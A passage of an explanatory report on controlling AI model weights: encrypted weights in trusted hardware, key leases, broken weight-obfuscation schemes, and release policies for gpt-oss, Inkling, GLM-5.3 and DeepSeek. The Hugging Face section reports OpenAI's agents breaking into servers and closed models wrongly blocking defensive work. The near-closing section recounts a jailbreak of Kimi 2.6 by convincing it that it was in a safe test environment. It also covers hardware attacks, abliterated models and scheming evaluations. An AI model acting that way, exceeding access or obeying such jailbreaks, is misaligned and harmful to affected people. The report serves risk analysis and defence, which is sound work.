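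Civilian customers of hosted services face this risk too. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* describes a sudden shutdown on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched its newest commercial models. A hospital or bank with its own copy of a model could have kept using it through such a shutdown.

However, irrevocable access leaves the developer with little protection if the customer breaks its promises. Anthropic was willing to risk losing its government business over two uses it considered dangerous, yet it could not have detected either one on the department's systems. The customer always has a remedy if it stops trusting the supplier. As Lin said in March, the department "could just stop using Claude" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*).

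Anthropic's lack of control also helped it, because the evidence that it had no off switch undermined the government's main technical argument. If a developer builds an off switch to prevent misuse, military customers may refuse the model because of it. A decryption key that expires on an agreed date would not require a remote command, and the customer could plan around the date. But a customer who needed the model after that date would still depend on the developer for a new key.

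## Encrypted weights on hardware the developer does not own

A decryption key that expires can limit how long a customer uses a model, but only if the customer never gets hold of the decrypted weights. Ordinary encryption protects a file on a disk or in transit, but a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and whoever administers the computer can then copy them from memory. Cryptographers have ways to compute on data that stays encrypted, but Yang, Tang and colleagues note in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (2025) that these take orders of magnitude more time and resources than running the model normally.

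Confidential computing is a more practical alternative. The processor sets aside a protected area, known as a trusted execution environment, and stops the rest of the machine, including the operating system, from reading its memory. A hospital could therefore run the model on its own server without being able to read the weights. Large models also need graphics chips (GPUs), so the protection has to cover those too. NVIDIA has built this protection into its H100 and Blackwell chips.

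### How the key reaches the protected memory

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a design for this, written by Anthropic with a security company that has since renamed itself Irregular. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes a similar process for models on customers' premises. Combining the two gives these steps:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and builds the program that will run them. It gives the key to a key service, along with a policy that states which software and hardware may receive it.
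2. The customer starts the program. The hardware measures the software, which means that it computes hashes of the operating system, the model server and the relevant settings. A change to any of them changes the measurements.
3. The key service sends a random number. The processor puts the number and the measurements into a report and signs it with a secret key of its own. This signed report is the attestation, and the random number stops anyone from reusing an old one. The GPU supplies similar evidence.
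4. The key service checks the signatures, compares the measurements with the policy, and confirms who is asking.
5. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the model's key so that only the protected program can read it, and sends it.
6. The program decrypts the weights inside the protected memory and starts to answer requests.

The identity check in step 4 is necessary because a competitor could run the same software on the same type of machine. The policy should therefore name the approved customer, and the release authority should approve the policy. If an engineer took the hospital's files to a start-up, the start-up would have the encrypted files but no key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn, though, that a thief could store the encrypted files until the key leaks or someone breaks the encryption.

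The customer also needs to know that the developer's program won't send the customer's data elsewhere. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest letting each party inspect the source code and build the program independently. If the build process always turns the same code into the same program, the customer can check that its build matches the developer's.

### A 24-hour key lease

If the key service doesn't release the key, the model can't start. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* includes a test in which the developer disables a key, and decryption is expected to fail when the machine boots or the program starts. But a model that is already running has its weights in memory, and a server may run for months between restarts.

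To end access sooner, the developer can build in a lease that the program must renew regularly. If the lease runs out, the program stops answering and erases both the key and the decrypted weights. A customer who removed the lease check would change the program's measurements, so the key service would refuse to give it the key. The program also needs a clock that the customer can't turn back.

Suppose the hospital's lease lasts 24 hours and the program renews it at 9 a.m. every day. If the developer revokes access at 10 a.m. on Monday, the hospital can keep using the model for 23 hours. If the developer waits until 8 a.m. on Tuesday, the hospital has one hour left. The average delay over all possible revocation times is 12 hours, and the longest is just under 24.

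The hospital probably wouldn't accept this schedule, because the model would stop if the key service were down for a few minutes at 9 a.m. To survive an outage, the program has to renew the lease before it runs out. If the lease lasts *L* hours and the program renews it every *R* hours, the lease always has between *L* − *R* and *L* hours left. That is how long the model can keep running after a revocation or without the key service.

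| Lease and renewal | Use after revocation | Outage the model will certainly survive |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours, renewed every 24 hours | Up to 24 hours | None |
| 24 hours, renewed every 12 hours | 12 to 24 hours | 12 hours |
| 24 hours, renewed every hour | 23 to 24 hours | 23 hours |
| 1 hour, renewed every 30 minutes | 30 to 60 minutes | 30 minutes |
| No lease, key needed only at start-up | Until the next restart | Any length, if the server stays on |

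The developer could also make the program stop as soon as it receives a refusal, instead of waiting for the lease to end. But the customer controls the network and could block the message, so the developer should assume that the customer will keep using the model until the lease ends. If the customer has several servers, it can use the model until the last of their leases ends.

Emergency repairs, like outages, can interrupt a customer's service. According to NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling*, a repair that changes any measured software stops the release of keys until someone has reviewed and approved the new measurements. A hospital that installed an urgent security fix could be without its model while it waited. The contract should specify how quickly the developer must respond.

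### Who controls the key service

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to put the key service. A cloud company's own key service is the easiest to set up. But anyone who took over the developer's administrator account could edit the policy and decrypt the weights, and the cloud company itself could bypass the policy.

The developer can instead run a key service on its own machine. The developer then has to build the service securely, and the customer's server needs a network connection to reach it.

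The key service can also run inside the protected area, so the key never leaves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, effectively requires this for models whose theft would be most dangerous. This protects well against theft, but the developer still needs a way to stop the service.

In NVIDIA's process, the developer loads the keys and the policy into a key service on the customer's premises. This can work without an internet connection, which would suit a classified network like the Pentagon's. But the developer can then revoke access only if it can still reach the key service or if it put an end date in the policy beforehand.

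NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the design says that the developer "retains exclusive control of model weights". That is hard to reconcile with running the key service in the customer's building. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a party other than the developer could technically decrypt the weights if it controls the key service and only software policies protect that service. A hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for storing keys, would reduce this risk, and NVIDIA's design allows for one.

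The people who run the key service are a risk wherever it is hosted. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* claims protection against an administrator who tries to read the model's memory or copy unencrypted weights from a disk, but not against a compromised administrator of the key service. Confidential computing therefore reduces the number of insiders the developer has to trust, from everyone who runs the customer's servers to the few who can change the policy.

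The developer can require two people to approve each policy change and should log every release of a key. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a program needs to decrypt the weights. They also stress that the policy must stop accepting old versions of the program, particularly those with known security flaws.

### Gemini on customers' premises

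Google offers its Gemini models to organisations that can't send their data to an outside cloud. In *NVIDIA Brings Agentic AI Reasoning to Enterprises With Google Cloud*, Hecht announced that the models would run in customers' own data centres on Google Distributed Cloud, with NVIDIA's confidential computing. Google Cloud manages the infrastructure, even though it is in the customer's building. NVIDIA says that Google Distributed Cloud also supports air-gapped sites.

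According to IT-Online, the companies claim that nobody can view or change customers' prompts or fine-tuning data, and that the technology also protects the sensitive code in the Gemini models from unauthorised access. It is not publicly clear who holds the decryption keys, whether they expire, or what happens to them at an air-gapped site. No outside test of Gemini's protection on customers' premises seems to have been published.

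Other developers use the same hardware. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists SpaceXAI, which protects its weights on Dell's on-premises systems, and Deepgram, a voice AI company that works with the security firm Fortanix. In NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*, one Fortanix product handles attestation and policy, and another stores and releases the keys. A customer can run Fortanix's software on its own premises or use it as an online service, so the developer needs to record who operates the key service even when the supplier is known.

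A product described as "confidential" may protect only the user's data. Cohere's *Security Model* states that the goal of Model Vault Encrypted is to hide prompts and responses from everyone involved in running the service, including Cohere. Protecting the weights from a customer is a separate goal that needs its own design.

Outsiders have tested parts of these systems. A reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic cites a 2023 review by the security firm NCC Group, which examined Amazon's claim that its staff can't get into customers' machines on its Nitro system, which supports confidential computing. NVIDIA's technology is harder to check because it is proprietary and lacks public specifications. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to piece together how it works from scattered sources.

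### Physical attacks on protected hardware

A customer with the server in its own building can open it up, which most users of a cloud service can't do. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix announced TEE.fail, an attack that defeats the protected areas in recent Intel and AMD processors. SecurityWeek noted that the attack requires physical access to the machine. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the equipment costs less than $1,000 and that two related attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, had appeared only weeks earlier.

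In some cases the researchers extracted the secret keys that processors use to sign attestations, including from fully updated machines. A stolen signing key undermines the release of model keys, because an attacker can use it to make an unprotected machine look protected. The researchers also showed that this could defeat NVIDIA's protection for GPUs. If an attacker obtained the decrypted weights this way, they could run them without the developer's program, and the lease would no longer limit their use.

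Intel and AMD published advisories, but SC Media reported that neither company intended to issue a fix. Many of these systems are not designed to prevent physical attacks. NVIDIA excludes them from its threat model, and so does *PAL*M* (2026), a research system that uses attestation to prove facts about generative models. For the most dangerous models, by contrast, RAND recommends protected areas that resist physical attack.

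For now, a developer that distrusts the customer needs to control physical access to the server. It could put the machine in a third party's data centre, or agree with the customer on locked cabinets and inspections. The key service could also accept only named machines at a known site, though that would not help if the attacker had a signing key from one of them. Confidential computing is much more useful to a developer that trusts the customer and worries mainly about remote hackers, since they don't have physical access to the server.

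### Weights that recipients can use but not recover

Some researchers have tried to protect weights without special hardware. A secure weight release scheme alters the weights before the developer shares them, so that the recipient can run the model but can't work out the original weights. If a scheme like this worked, people could use a protected model offline on an ordinary computer.

Yang and colleagues define such a scheme as five procedures. *Train* produces the original weights *W* from data, and *Run* uses *W* to turn an input into an output. *KGen* creates keys, if the scheme needs any. *Release* turns *W* into the altered weights *W′*, which the recipient uses through *Run′*. The scheme is correct if *Run′* gives the same output as *Run*, within a small tolerance.

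They then define security through games, as cryptographers usually do. In each game an attacker receives *W′* and tries to do something that the scheme is meant to prevent:

- **Weight recovery.** The attacker produces a guess, *W\**, and wins if it is close enough to *W*. The scheme is secure if every efficient attacker's chance of winning is at most ε, a negligibly small number.
- **Efficient inference.** Some schemes deliberately make the altered model slow. The attacker wins by getting the same output with less computation than *Run′* needs.
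- **Indistinguishability.** The attacker sees two different sets of original weights, trained on the same data, and altered weights made from one of them. It wins by identifying which one. The measure of its success is 2 × |Pr(win) − ½|, so guessing at random scores 0 and always being right scores 1.

Yang and colleagues regard preventing weight recovery as the weakest of these goals, because an attacker can do a lot of harm without the exact original weights. They prove that a scheme that fails to prevent recovery also fails at the other two. The proof for efficient inference assumes that recovering the weights and running them takes much less computation than one slow run. That may not be true for a single short answer, but an attacker only has to recover the weights once, so doing so soon saves computation if the attacker wants many answers.

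Their test case is TaylorMLP, which *Taylor Unswift* (2024) introduced. It alters weights in the model's multilayer perceptrons, a type of layer that most language models contain. In the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, it alters about a fifth of the weights.

TaylorMLP uses a Taylor series, a standard way of approximating a curve near a chosen point with a sum of simple terms. For example, close to *x* = 0 the function *e*^*x* is roughly 1 + *x* + *x*²/2 + *x*³/6. At *x* = 0.5 this gives 1.646, while the true value is 1.649. TaylorMLP replaces part of each layer's calculation with a similar sum:

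*y*ᵢ ≈ Σₙ ⟨Θᵢ,ₙ, (*z* − *z*₀)ⁿ⟩, for *n* = 0 to *N*

Here *z* is a list of numbers from the previous step, *z*₀ is the chosen point, and *y*ᵢ is one of the layer's outputs. The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The developer calculates the coefficients Θ from the original weights and releases them instead of the weights. The recipient must compute many more terms than usual, which can make the model up to eight times slower. The developer can give away this slow version and keep the fast one for authorised users.

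Yang and colleagues found that the coefficients did not hide the weights. They tested six models with 125 million to 13 billion weights and, in each, recovered more than 99.7% of the altered weights to within 1% of their true values. Recovery for the largest model took less than ten minutes on a computer without a GPU and cost an estimated 22 cents.

This result concerns one scheme, and a better one may be possible. But the TaylorMLP paper tested the scheme's accuracy and speed without giving a formal definition of security or a proof. Yang and colleagues recommend that future schemes have both, and that skilled attackers try to break them before release. A developer can't fix a broken scheme after release by switching to another, because people already have the altered weights. TaylorMLP also has no key, so even if it had worked, the developer could not have revoked anyone's access.

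Another approach runs most of the calculation on an ordinary GPU using disguised weights, while a protected area of the processor handles the secrets. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) studies this arrangement and does not claim a formal guarantee that the weights are safe from extraction. It also finds that changing the secret key more often can make extraction easier, although frequent key changes are normally good security practice.

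### Copying a model's behaviour from its outputs

Protected hardware and altered weights do not prevent distillation, because it needs only the model's answers. Yang and colleagues had to allow for this in their definition of efficient inference, since without a limit on computation an attacker could win by distilling the slow model into a faster one.

A developer that hosts its own model can look for customers who seem to be collecting answers for training. In NVIDIA's design, the developer can't do this because it doesn't see the inputs or outputs. It could instead build a daily limit on answers into the measured program, where the customer can't remove it. The limit would have to allow the hospital's normal work, and a customer could still collect that many answers every day.

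## Deciding whether to publish weights: gpt-oss, Inkling, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek

Key leases and daily limits work only while the developer's own program controls access to the weights. A developer that publishes the weights gives up these controls permanently, so it has to judge the danger first. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss in August 2025, and in 2026 Thinking Machines, a US developer, did it for Inkling and Z.AI did it for GLM-5.3. In December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy for making the same decision about its future models.

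### Turning a threat model into a decision

The framework that Concordia AI wrote with Z.AI offers a general method. Tse and colleagues ask the developer to consider four things together:

- *Deployment environment*: where people will run the model, and who will oversee it there.
- *Threat source*: who might misuse the model, and what could go wrong by accident.
- *Enabling capability*: what someone could get the model to do, including by retraining it.
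- *Societal resilience*: how well society can withstand the resulting harm and recover from it.

A release is unacceptable when the environment, the threat sources and the model's capability together create more risk than society can absorb. Tse and colleagues give no formula for this and recommend an overall judgement. That judgement can change over time. For example, a model that is good at finding software flaws becomes less dangerous once companies have fixed the flaws it can find.

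Publishing a model's weights gives all four of the framework's kinds of actor access at once, from ordinary users to organisations with resources comparable to a developer's, and the developer can't exclude any of them. Tse and colleagues therefore argue that a published model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one.

Suppose a developer scores its models from 0 to 100 on a test of cyberattack skills and refuses to host any model that scores above 60. A new model scores 45 with its safeguards on, so the developer can host it. The limit for publishing weights is lower, at 50, because the developer can't ban people who misuse a model they have downloaded. The developer also has to judge published weights by the score an expert attacker could reach by retraining the model. If that score is 55, the developer shouldn't publish the weights.

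The framework sorts the results into three zones:

| Zone | Meaning | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that someone has altered to cause harm | Publish the weights, with documentation and a way to collect reports of problems |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only if the developer and the hosting sites take extra measures | Restrict access or release in stages |
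| Red | The model crosses a red line, meaning an outcome the developer has ruled unacceptable | Suspend or postpone the release |

The yellow zone is the hardest to manage because the service-level safeguards that limit a hosted model's risk don't come with the weights. The remaining risk depends largely on whether the model's safety training survives further training, and it often doesn't. Tse and colleagues cite research in which attackers didn't need to collect harmful examples for retraining because they could get the model to write them. They also warn that the usual tests can make safeguards look more durable than they are. A developer should therefore report its risk estimate with a wider margin of error than it would for a hosted model.

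### gpt-oss: retraining a model as an attacker would

OpenAI's researchers tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could before publishing it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe this method, which they call malicious fine-tuning, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They simulated an attacker with machine learning expertise, specialist data and plenty of computing power. Such an attacker would rank at or near the top of the Concordia AI and Z.AI scale and can train a model to stop refusing, so OpenAI would have learned little from testing how often the original model refused.

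The researchers focused on biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The model could browse the web as it worked. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. The model could write and run code during these challenges.

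Wallace and colleagues then compared the retrained models with o3, a closed model, and with other developers' open-weight models. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the capability level at which its safety policy requires stronger protection. The retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3 in both fields, which suggested that it was also below that level. It might have slightly increased what people could do in biology with open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. Wallace and colleagues write that these results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

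The comparison with o3 tested whether gpt-oss could become too dangerous by OpenAI's own standard, and the comparison with other open models tested how much it would add to what attackers already had. A model can pass one test and fail the other, because it might be well below "High" but far ahead of anything else people can download, or above "High" but no better than a model that is already public.

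The study is a much better guide to published weights than a test of the model as shipped. Tse and colleagues explain that ordinary tests, in which someone types prompts and reads the answers, give only a lower bound on the worst a model can do. They say that simulated tampering gives a tighter upper bound, but it also shows only what one team achieved with the methods it tried. Another team might do better, particularly a few years later, because people will keep improving the training methods and software they can combine with the unchanged gpt-oss weights.

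The study has other limits. OpenAI ran it and benefited from a favourable result. Outsiders can attack the published weights, but they can't repeat the work exactly without OpenAI's training tools and data. The study examined deliberate misuse in two fields, so it provides little evidence about large-scale manipulation or accidents. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can unintentionally weaken a model's safety training. A hospital could do this when adapting a model to its own records, and a test of the worst an attacker can do would not show how often it happens.

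### Inkling: the model and its surroundings

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) explains why the company decided to release Inkling and a smaller version, Inkling-Small. It divides the decision into two questions: whether the model is safe, and whether the people and organisations who would have to deal with misuse, which the company calls "the ecosystem", are ready for it.

Thinking Machines ran its own evaluations of the model, gave four outside organisations early access to test it, and did a fine-tuning study to find the worst it could do.

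The company's own evaluations covered weapons and offensive hacking, and tested what the models knew and whether they could apply it in realistic settings. Other evaluations covered direct requests for harmful content and misuse of the models' ability to operate tools. The company also paired harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. These pairs can help identify models that refuse everything suspicious as well as models that refuse too little.

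The outside organisations each took a different area:

| Organisation | What it tested |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | General misuse, judged by the company's own rules for the model |
| Handshake AI | Conversations with vulnerable users, including about suicide, eating disorders and child safety |
| FAR.AI | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and cyberattacks |
| Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage, and whether the model can tell that someone is testing it |

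Thinking Machines concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It reported that both models performed in line with existing ones in its internal evaluations. This result is relative, so if the existing models give dangerous help, a model in line with them does too. The company accepted that matching existing models was not enough to justify a release. It also considered whether Inkling would make a harmful ability easier to use, because the model handles several kinds of input and people can easily customise it.

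The company says less about how it judged the ecosystem's readiness. It describes readiness as layers of defence. Organisations should be able to patch their systems early or catch an attack in progress, and researchers should develop ways for AI models to strengthen defences at scale. It doesn't say how to measure readiness or how much would be enough. This may not have mattered much for Inkling, since the model was behind the frontier and the company's case depended on how little it would add, but it would matter a great deal for a model ahead of every other open one.

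Thinking Machines acknowledges that preparing the ecosystem is difficult because defenders learn by working with capable models, but each expansion of access also lets in more people who might misuse them. It proposes to widen access in steps, choosing at each step the most open option that the evidence supports. A model too dangerous to publish now might be safe to publish later, after defences improve. The company is also studying whether a developer can remove specialised dangerous knowledge from a model without reducing its general intelligence, which it describes as an open research question.

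### Marginal risk and how it accumulates

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both relied partly on marginal risk, which is the extra harm that a release would cause:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

The expected harm without the release is rarely zero, because attackers already have textbooks, search engines and other models. Suppose criminals would carry out 50 successful attacks next year using existing tools, and 52 if a developer published a new model. The marginal risk is two attacks, even if the criminals use the new model in 30 of the 52, because they would have carried out 28 of those without it.

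This is a good reason not to withhold a model just because someone could misuse it. If the model adds nothing to what attackers can already do, withholding it prevents no harm and deprives everyone else of its benefits. But the result depends heavily on what the developer counts as already available. A closed model may have the same dangerous ability, but its host can filter requests and ban accounts, so attackers can't rely on it. A developer that treats the closed model as equally available will underestimate how much its own release adds. Tse and colleagues report that most current evaluations don't systematically compare models with what is already available.

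Small increases can also accumulate. Suppose every developer follows the same rule and publishes a model only if it is no more than 5% more capable, on some dangerous task, than the best open model at the time. Each release then becomes part of the baseline for the next one. After *n* releases, the best open model could be (1.05)^*n* times as capable as the original:

| Releases | Increase over the latest baseline | Increase over the original baseline |
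|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 5% | 22% |
| 10 | 5% | 63% |
| 15 | 5% | 108% |

By the fifteenth release, capability has more than doubled, although nobody has broken the rule. If five developers take turns, each has published only three models and can truthfully say that its releases added little. A rule that allowed each model at most a 20% increase over the original baseline would have stopped the fourth release.

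Harm may not rise in proportion to capability, though. Tse and colleagues tell developers to pay particular attention to "bottleneck" capabilities, the ones that most directly determine whether someone can carry out a harmful plan. If an attack needs six steps and the available models can help with five, several releases might add almost no risk, and then a small improvement could supply the missing step. An average score would hide this, so a developer needs to test each step separately.

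Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend warrants a different threshold. In a distribution record, the developer could state the increase over both the best open model on the day of release and a fixed baseline from, say, two years earlier.

### What each stage of the GLM-5.3 release could have stopped

Z.AI said it released GLM-5.3 in stages because the model's abilities could help both defenders and attackers. Vetted security partners tested the model first. Z.AI then widened access, including through an API that let other companies' programs send requests to a hosted model. It published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations and preparations. This account comes from Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.AI.

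Z.AI had different options at each stage:

| Stage | What Z.AI could learn | What it could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Tests by security partners | Whether experts could get dangerous help from the model | Retrain the model, delay the release or cancel it |
| Wider access and API | What a larger group of people tried to do with it | Add filters, ban accounts, correct the model or end the service |
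| Public weights | What people reported, or did in public | Publish a better version and ask sites to remove copies |

If the partners had found a serious problem, Z.AI could have fixed it before any attacker saw the model. This would have worked most reliably if the partners used the model on Z.AI's machines, because Z.AI would have had to trust any partner that received the weights to delete them. Tse and colleagues mention "controlled settings" but don't specify which arrangement applied.

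The API stage brings in many more users, who may find problems that a few experts missed. But API customers normally can't remove a model's safety training, so a developer that sees no serious misuse during this stage could easily underestimate what an attacker could do with the weights. Thinking Machines suggests hosted fine-tuning as another stage. Customers retrain the model on the developer's machines, so the developer can see what they train it to do and stop them if necessary.

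A stage also has to last long enough for problems to appear and for the developer to investigate a complaint, retrain the model and test it again. Tse and colleagues give no dates for GLM-5.3.

Waiting to publish the weights reduces the risk only if the developer acts on what it learns or defenders use the time to prepare. For example, the security partners could have used GLM-5.3 to find flaws in widely used software and helped to fix them before attackers had the same model. Whether they did isn't clear from Tse and colleagues' account. It is also unclear what result would have persuaded Z.AI to keep the weights private. Before the first stage begins, a developer should write down which results would stop it from publishing, since it will be under more pressure to publish once customers are using the model and expecting the weights.

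After publication, other people could make altered versions of GLM-5.3 and Z.AI could no longer recall the original.

### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek published its policy on 3 December 2026. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes three tiers, which depend on how a new model compares with existing ones:

| Tier | Capability in a given risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
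|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Analyse the red lines, reduce the risks and get the committee's approval |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Also show a sufficient safety margin below the red lines, and keep written records that someone can trace later |

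ITHome's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* reports that DeepSeek must consider a staged release for L2 models. If the company can't show a sufficient margin for an L3 model, it may delay publication, substitute another version or limit some of the model's abilities, according to Inc. Russia. Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* reports that two other Chinese developers, Alibaba and Tencent, have already released advanced models with reduced offensive hacking abilities.

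DeepSeek's policy covers four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably steer or shut down a model. DeepSeek assigns a separate tier in each area, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). A model might be L1 for biology, L2 for manipulation and L3 for cyberattacks. DeepSeek would then have to show a safety margin for cyberattacks before publishing it, even if the model's average performance was well behind that of its rivals.

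Developers disagree about whether loss of control should affect the decision to publish weights. Tse and colleagues leave it out of their discussion of open-model risks because they found no substantial evidence that publication makes it worse, but DeepSeek tests for it. The danger of a model acting against its users' wishes may be similar wherever the model runs, but a host can shut down its own copy.

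DeepSeek also separately assesses publishing a model's weights and offering the model through its website and API. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) reports that approval for the hosted service doesn't automatically authorise publication. A distribution record should make the same distinction because, even if the weights are identical, the recipients, the threats and the developer's ability to reverse its decision are different.

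*DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that every model DeepSeek considers publishing must go through the tests without service-level safeguards. This shows what an ordinary user would get from the downloaded file, including any refusals that remain in the weights. A capable attacker would retrain the model to remove those refusals. Press accounts of the policy don't mention any equivalent of OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning. If DeepSeek relies only on tests without safeguards, it will have measured the threat from only the weakest of the framework's four actors.

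#### Who approves a release

At DeepSeek, a new AI Technology Ethics Committee must approve the publication of weights for any L2 or L3 model, so it is unusually clear who authorizes a release. The committee must have at least seven members, including a chairperson and two vice chairpersons. Yicai Global reports that they come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee can invite external experts when necessary.

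The mix of members should help the committee spot practical problems, but they all appear to work for the company whose model they are judging. Some may come from the teams that built it or plan to sell it. External experts would be a stronger check if the committee had to invite them for every L3 decision and if they could put their disagreement in the written record. 刘 cautions that it is unclear whether companies will strictly keep voluntary promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

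The committee also has a lot of discretion. DeepSeek says its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and on an international discussion that is still at an early stage, according to Actualno. The published accounts give no number for a "sufficient" margin, so two committees could reach opposite decisions from the same test results without either breaking the policy. The written record would at least show later readers how the committee reasoned.

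#### Tiers that move

The tiers have the same weakness as any rule that uses the latest models as its baseline. Suppose DeepSeek has a model that is slightly better at cyberattacks than any open model, which makes it L2. If the committee hesitates and a competitor publishes a stronger model a month later, DeepSeek's model becomes L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval, even though its weights haven't changed. The top tier moves too, because a model at the frontier this year will probably be behind it next year.

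This is partly reasonable, since the competitor's release does reduce the marginal risk of DeepSeek's. But if every developer used the same tiers, each release would make the next one easier to approve. The red lines could prevent this if DeepSeek defined them by the harm a model could do and applied them to every tier, but in the published summaries, the detailed analysis of red lines starts at L2. A simple fix would be to keep a model in the tier it had when DeepSeek first tested it, unless the committee agreed to move it.

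#### DeepSeek's record on testing

DeepSeek has not yet announced a decision about a specific model under the policy, and its earlier record gives mixed evidence of how seriously it will apply the policy. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reported that the company did not appear to have done any safety testing before releasing its v3.2 model. South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for 'frontier risks', source says* (2025) had cited an unnamed person who said DeepSeek ran such evaluations internally. Both could be right if the company tested only some models or did not publish its results. DeepSeek received a failing grade in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), as did Mistral and the US company xAI.

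Publishing test results would be a change for the whole Chinese industry. Actualno cites the research company SemiAnalysis, which analyzed 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers and found published safety results for only 3.6% of them, or about 31.

### The 2026 argument over publishing weights

In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* quotes their argument that, to detect and simulate new threats, defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. The companies also wrote that open models make it easier to find and fix vulnerabilities. They acknowledged that the models have "real and distinct risks", but did not think a ban was the right response.

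Anthropic did not sign. A few days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply disputing the claim that open weights help people build safeguards, saying the opposite was "at least as likely". His objection there was about the effect of open weights on safety, not about whether governments should ban them.

An incident at Hugging Face supports the companies' side. After OpenAI's agents broke into its servers, Hugging Face tried to investigate with advanced closed models. The models' safeguards wrongly classified its work as an attack and blocked it, so it used open-weight models instead. The developer of a closed model could avoid this by giving approved defenders a version with fewer restrictions. But an organisation under attack can't wait for approval, so it would need to arrange access in advance, which small organisations are the least likely to do.

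Thinking Machines also argues that without strong open models, the expertise to train and run AI will become concentrated in a few companies, leaving everyone else less able to understand, adapt or govern the technology. This concentration is harder to weigh against the risk of an attack, because testing a single model can't measure it.

The safeguards on published models are easy to remove. Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an "abliterated" version, in which someone has removed its tendency to refuse. A search for that term on Hugging Face returned more than 8,000 models. Many are versions of the same models, but an ordinary user can download an unrestricted model without knowing how to make one.

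Mindgard also spent a week testing Kimi 2.6, an open model from Moonshot, and got past its restrictions by changing its instructions and convincing it that it was in a safe test environment. The model then produced attack plans and instructions for making chemical weapons. It also wrote instructions for a second, less restricted assistant. Mindgard reported the findings to Moonshot but had received no reply when CBS News published its story.

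The Kimi test is limited evidence against publication, because people get past the restrictions on closed models too. Garraghan called such jailbreaks common and relatively easy. CBS News also does not report whether anyone checked that the instructions would work, or whether they went beyond what an attacker could already find. Publication does, however, limit how a developer can respond to misuse. If someone jailbreaks a hosted model, the host may notice and can ban the account, as Anthropic did with people whose use of Claude could have supported biological weapons development. Moonshot can't see what people do with Kimi on their own machines.

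Much of the disagreement depends on whether attackers or defenders would benefit sooner. Thinking Machines gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic said had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and written working attacks for them. If everyone had received such a model at once, defenders would have had to find each flaw, write and test a fix, and persuade users to install it, while an attacker would have needed only one flaw that somebody had not yet fixed. The argument for a staged release is that defenders would do better if they had the model first. However, if developers never published the model and attackers obtained something similar anyway, defenders would be worse off.

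The balance may be different in biology, because nobody can distribute a vaccine as quickly as a software company can fix a flaw for millions of users with an update. A long head start would therefore help defenders less, and a developer would have more reason to keep a model private if it could provide serious help with biological weapons. This supports DeepSeek's decision to assess each area separately.

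Tse and colleagues argue that misuse of the largest open models is likely to come mainly from well-resourced actors, because running and retraining these models takes a lot of computing power and skill. This barrier weakens once someone shrinks a model or offers an unrestricted version as an online service.

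## Permitted derivatives: what licences allow and what recipients make

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't stop people from altering them, but it can attach a licence that sets terms for the altered versions. Some licences let a recipient do almost anything as long as it passes along a short notice. Others control what the recipient may call a new model, or ban particular uses. In practice, many of these terms have disappeared by the time someone builds the model into software.

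### Three licences compared

The MIT licence is a short, permissive software licence that many developers also use for models. Moonshot's *Modified MIT License* for Kimi K2 repeats its standard wording and adds one condition. For Kimi K3, whose weights came out in July 2026, Moonshot AI wrote a licence of its own. Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025) is the most restrictive of the three in this table:

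| Term | Standard MIT | Llama 4 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
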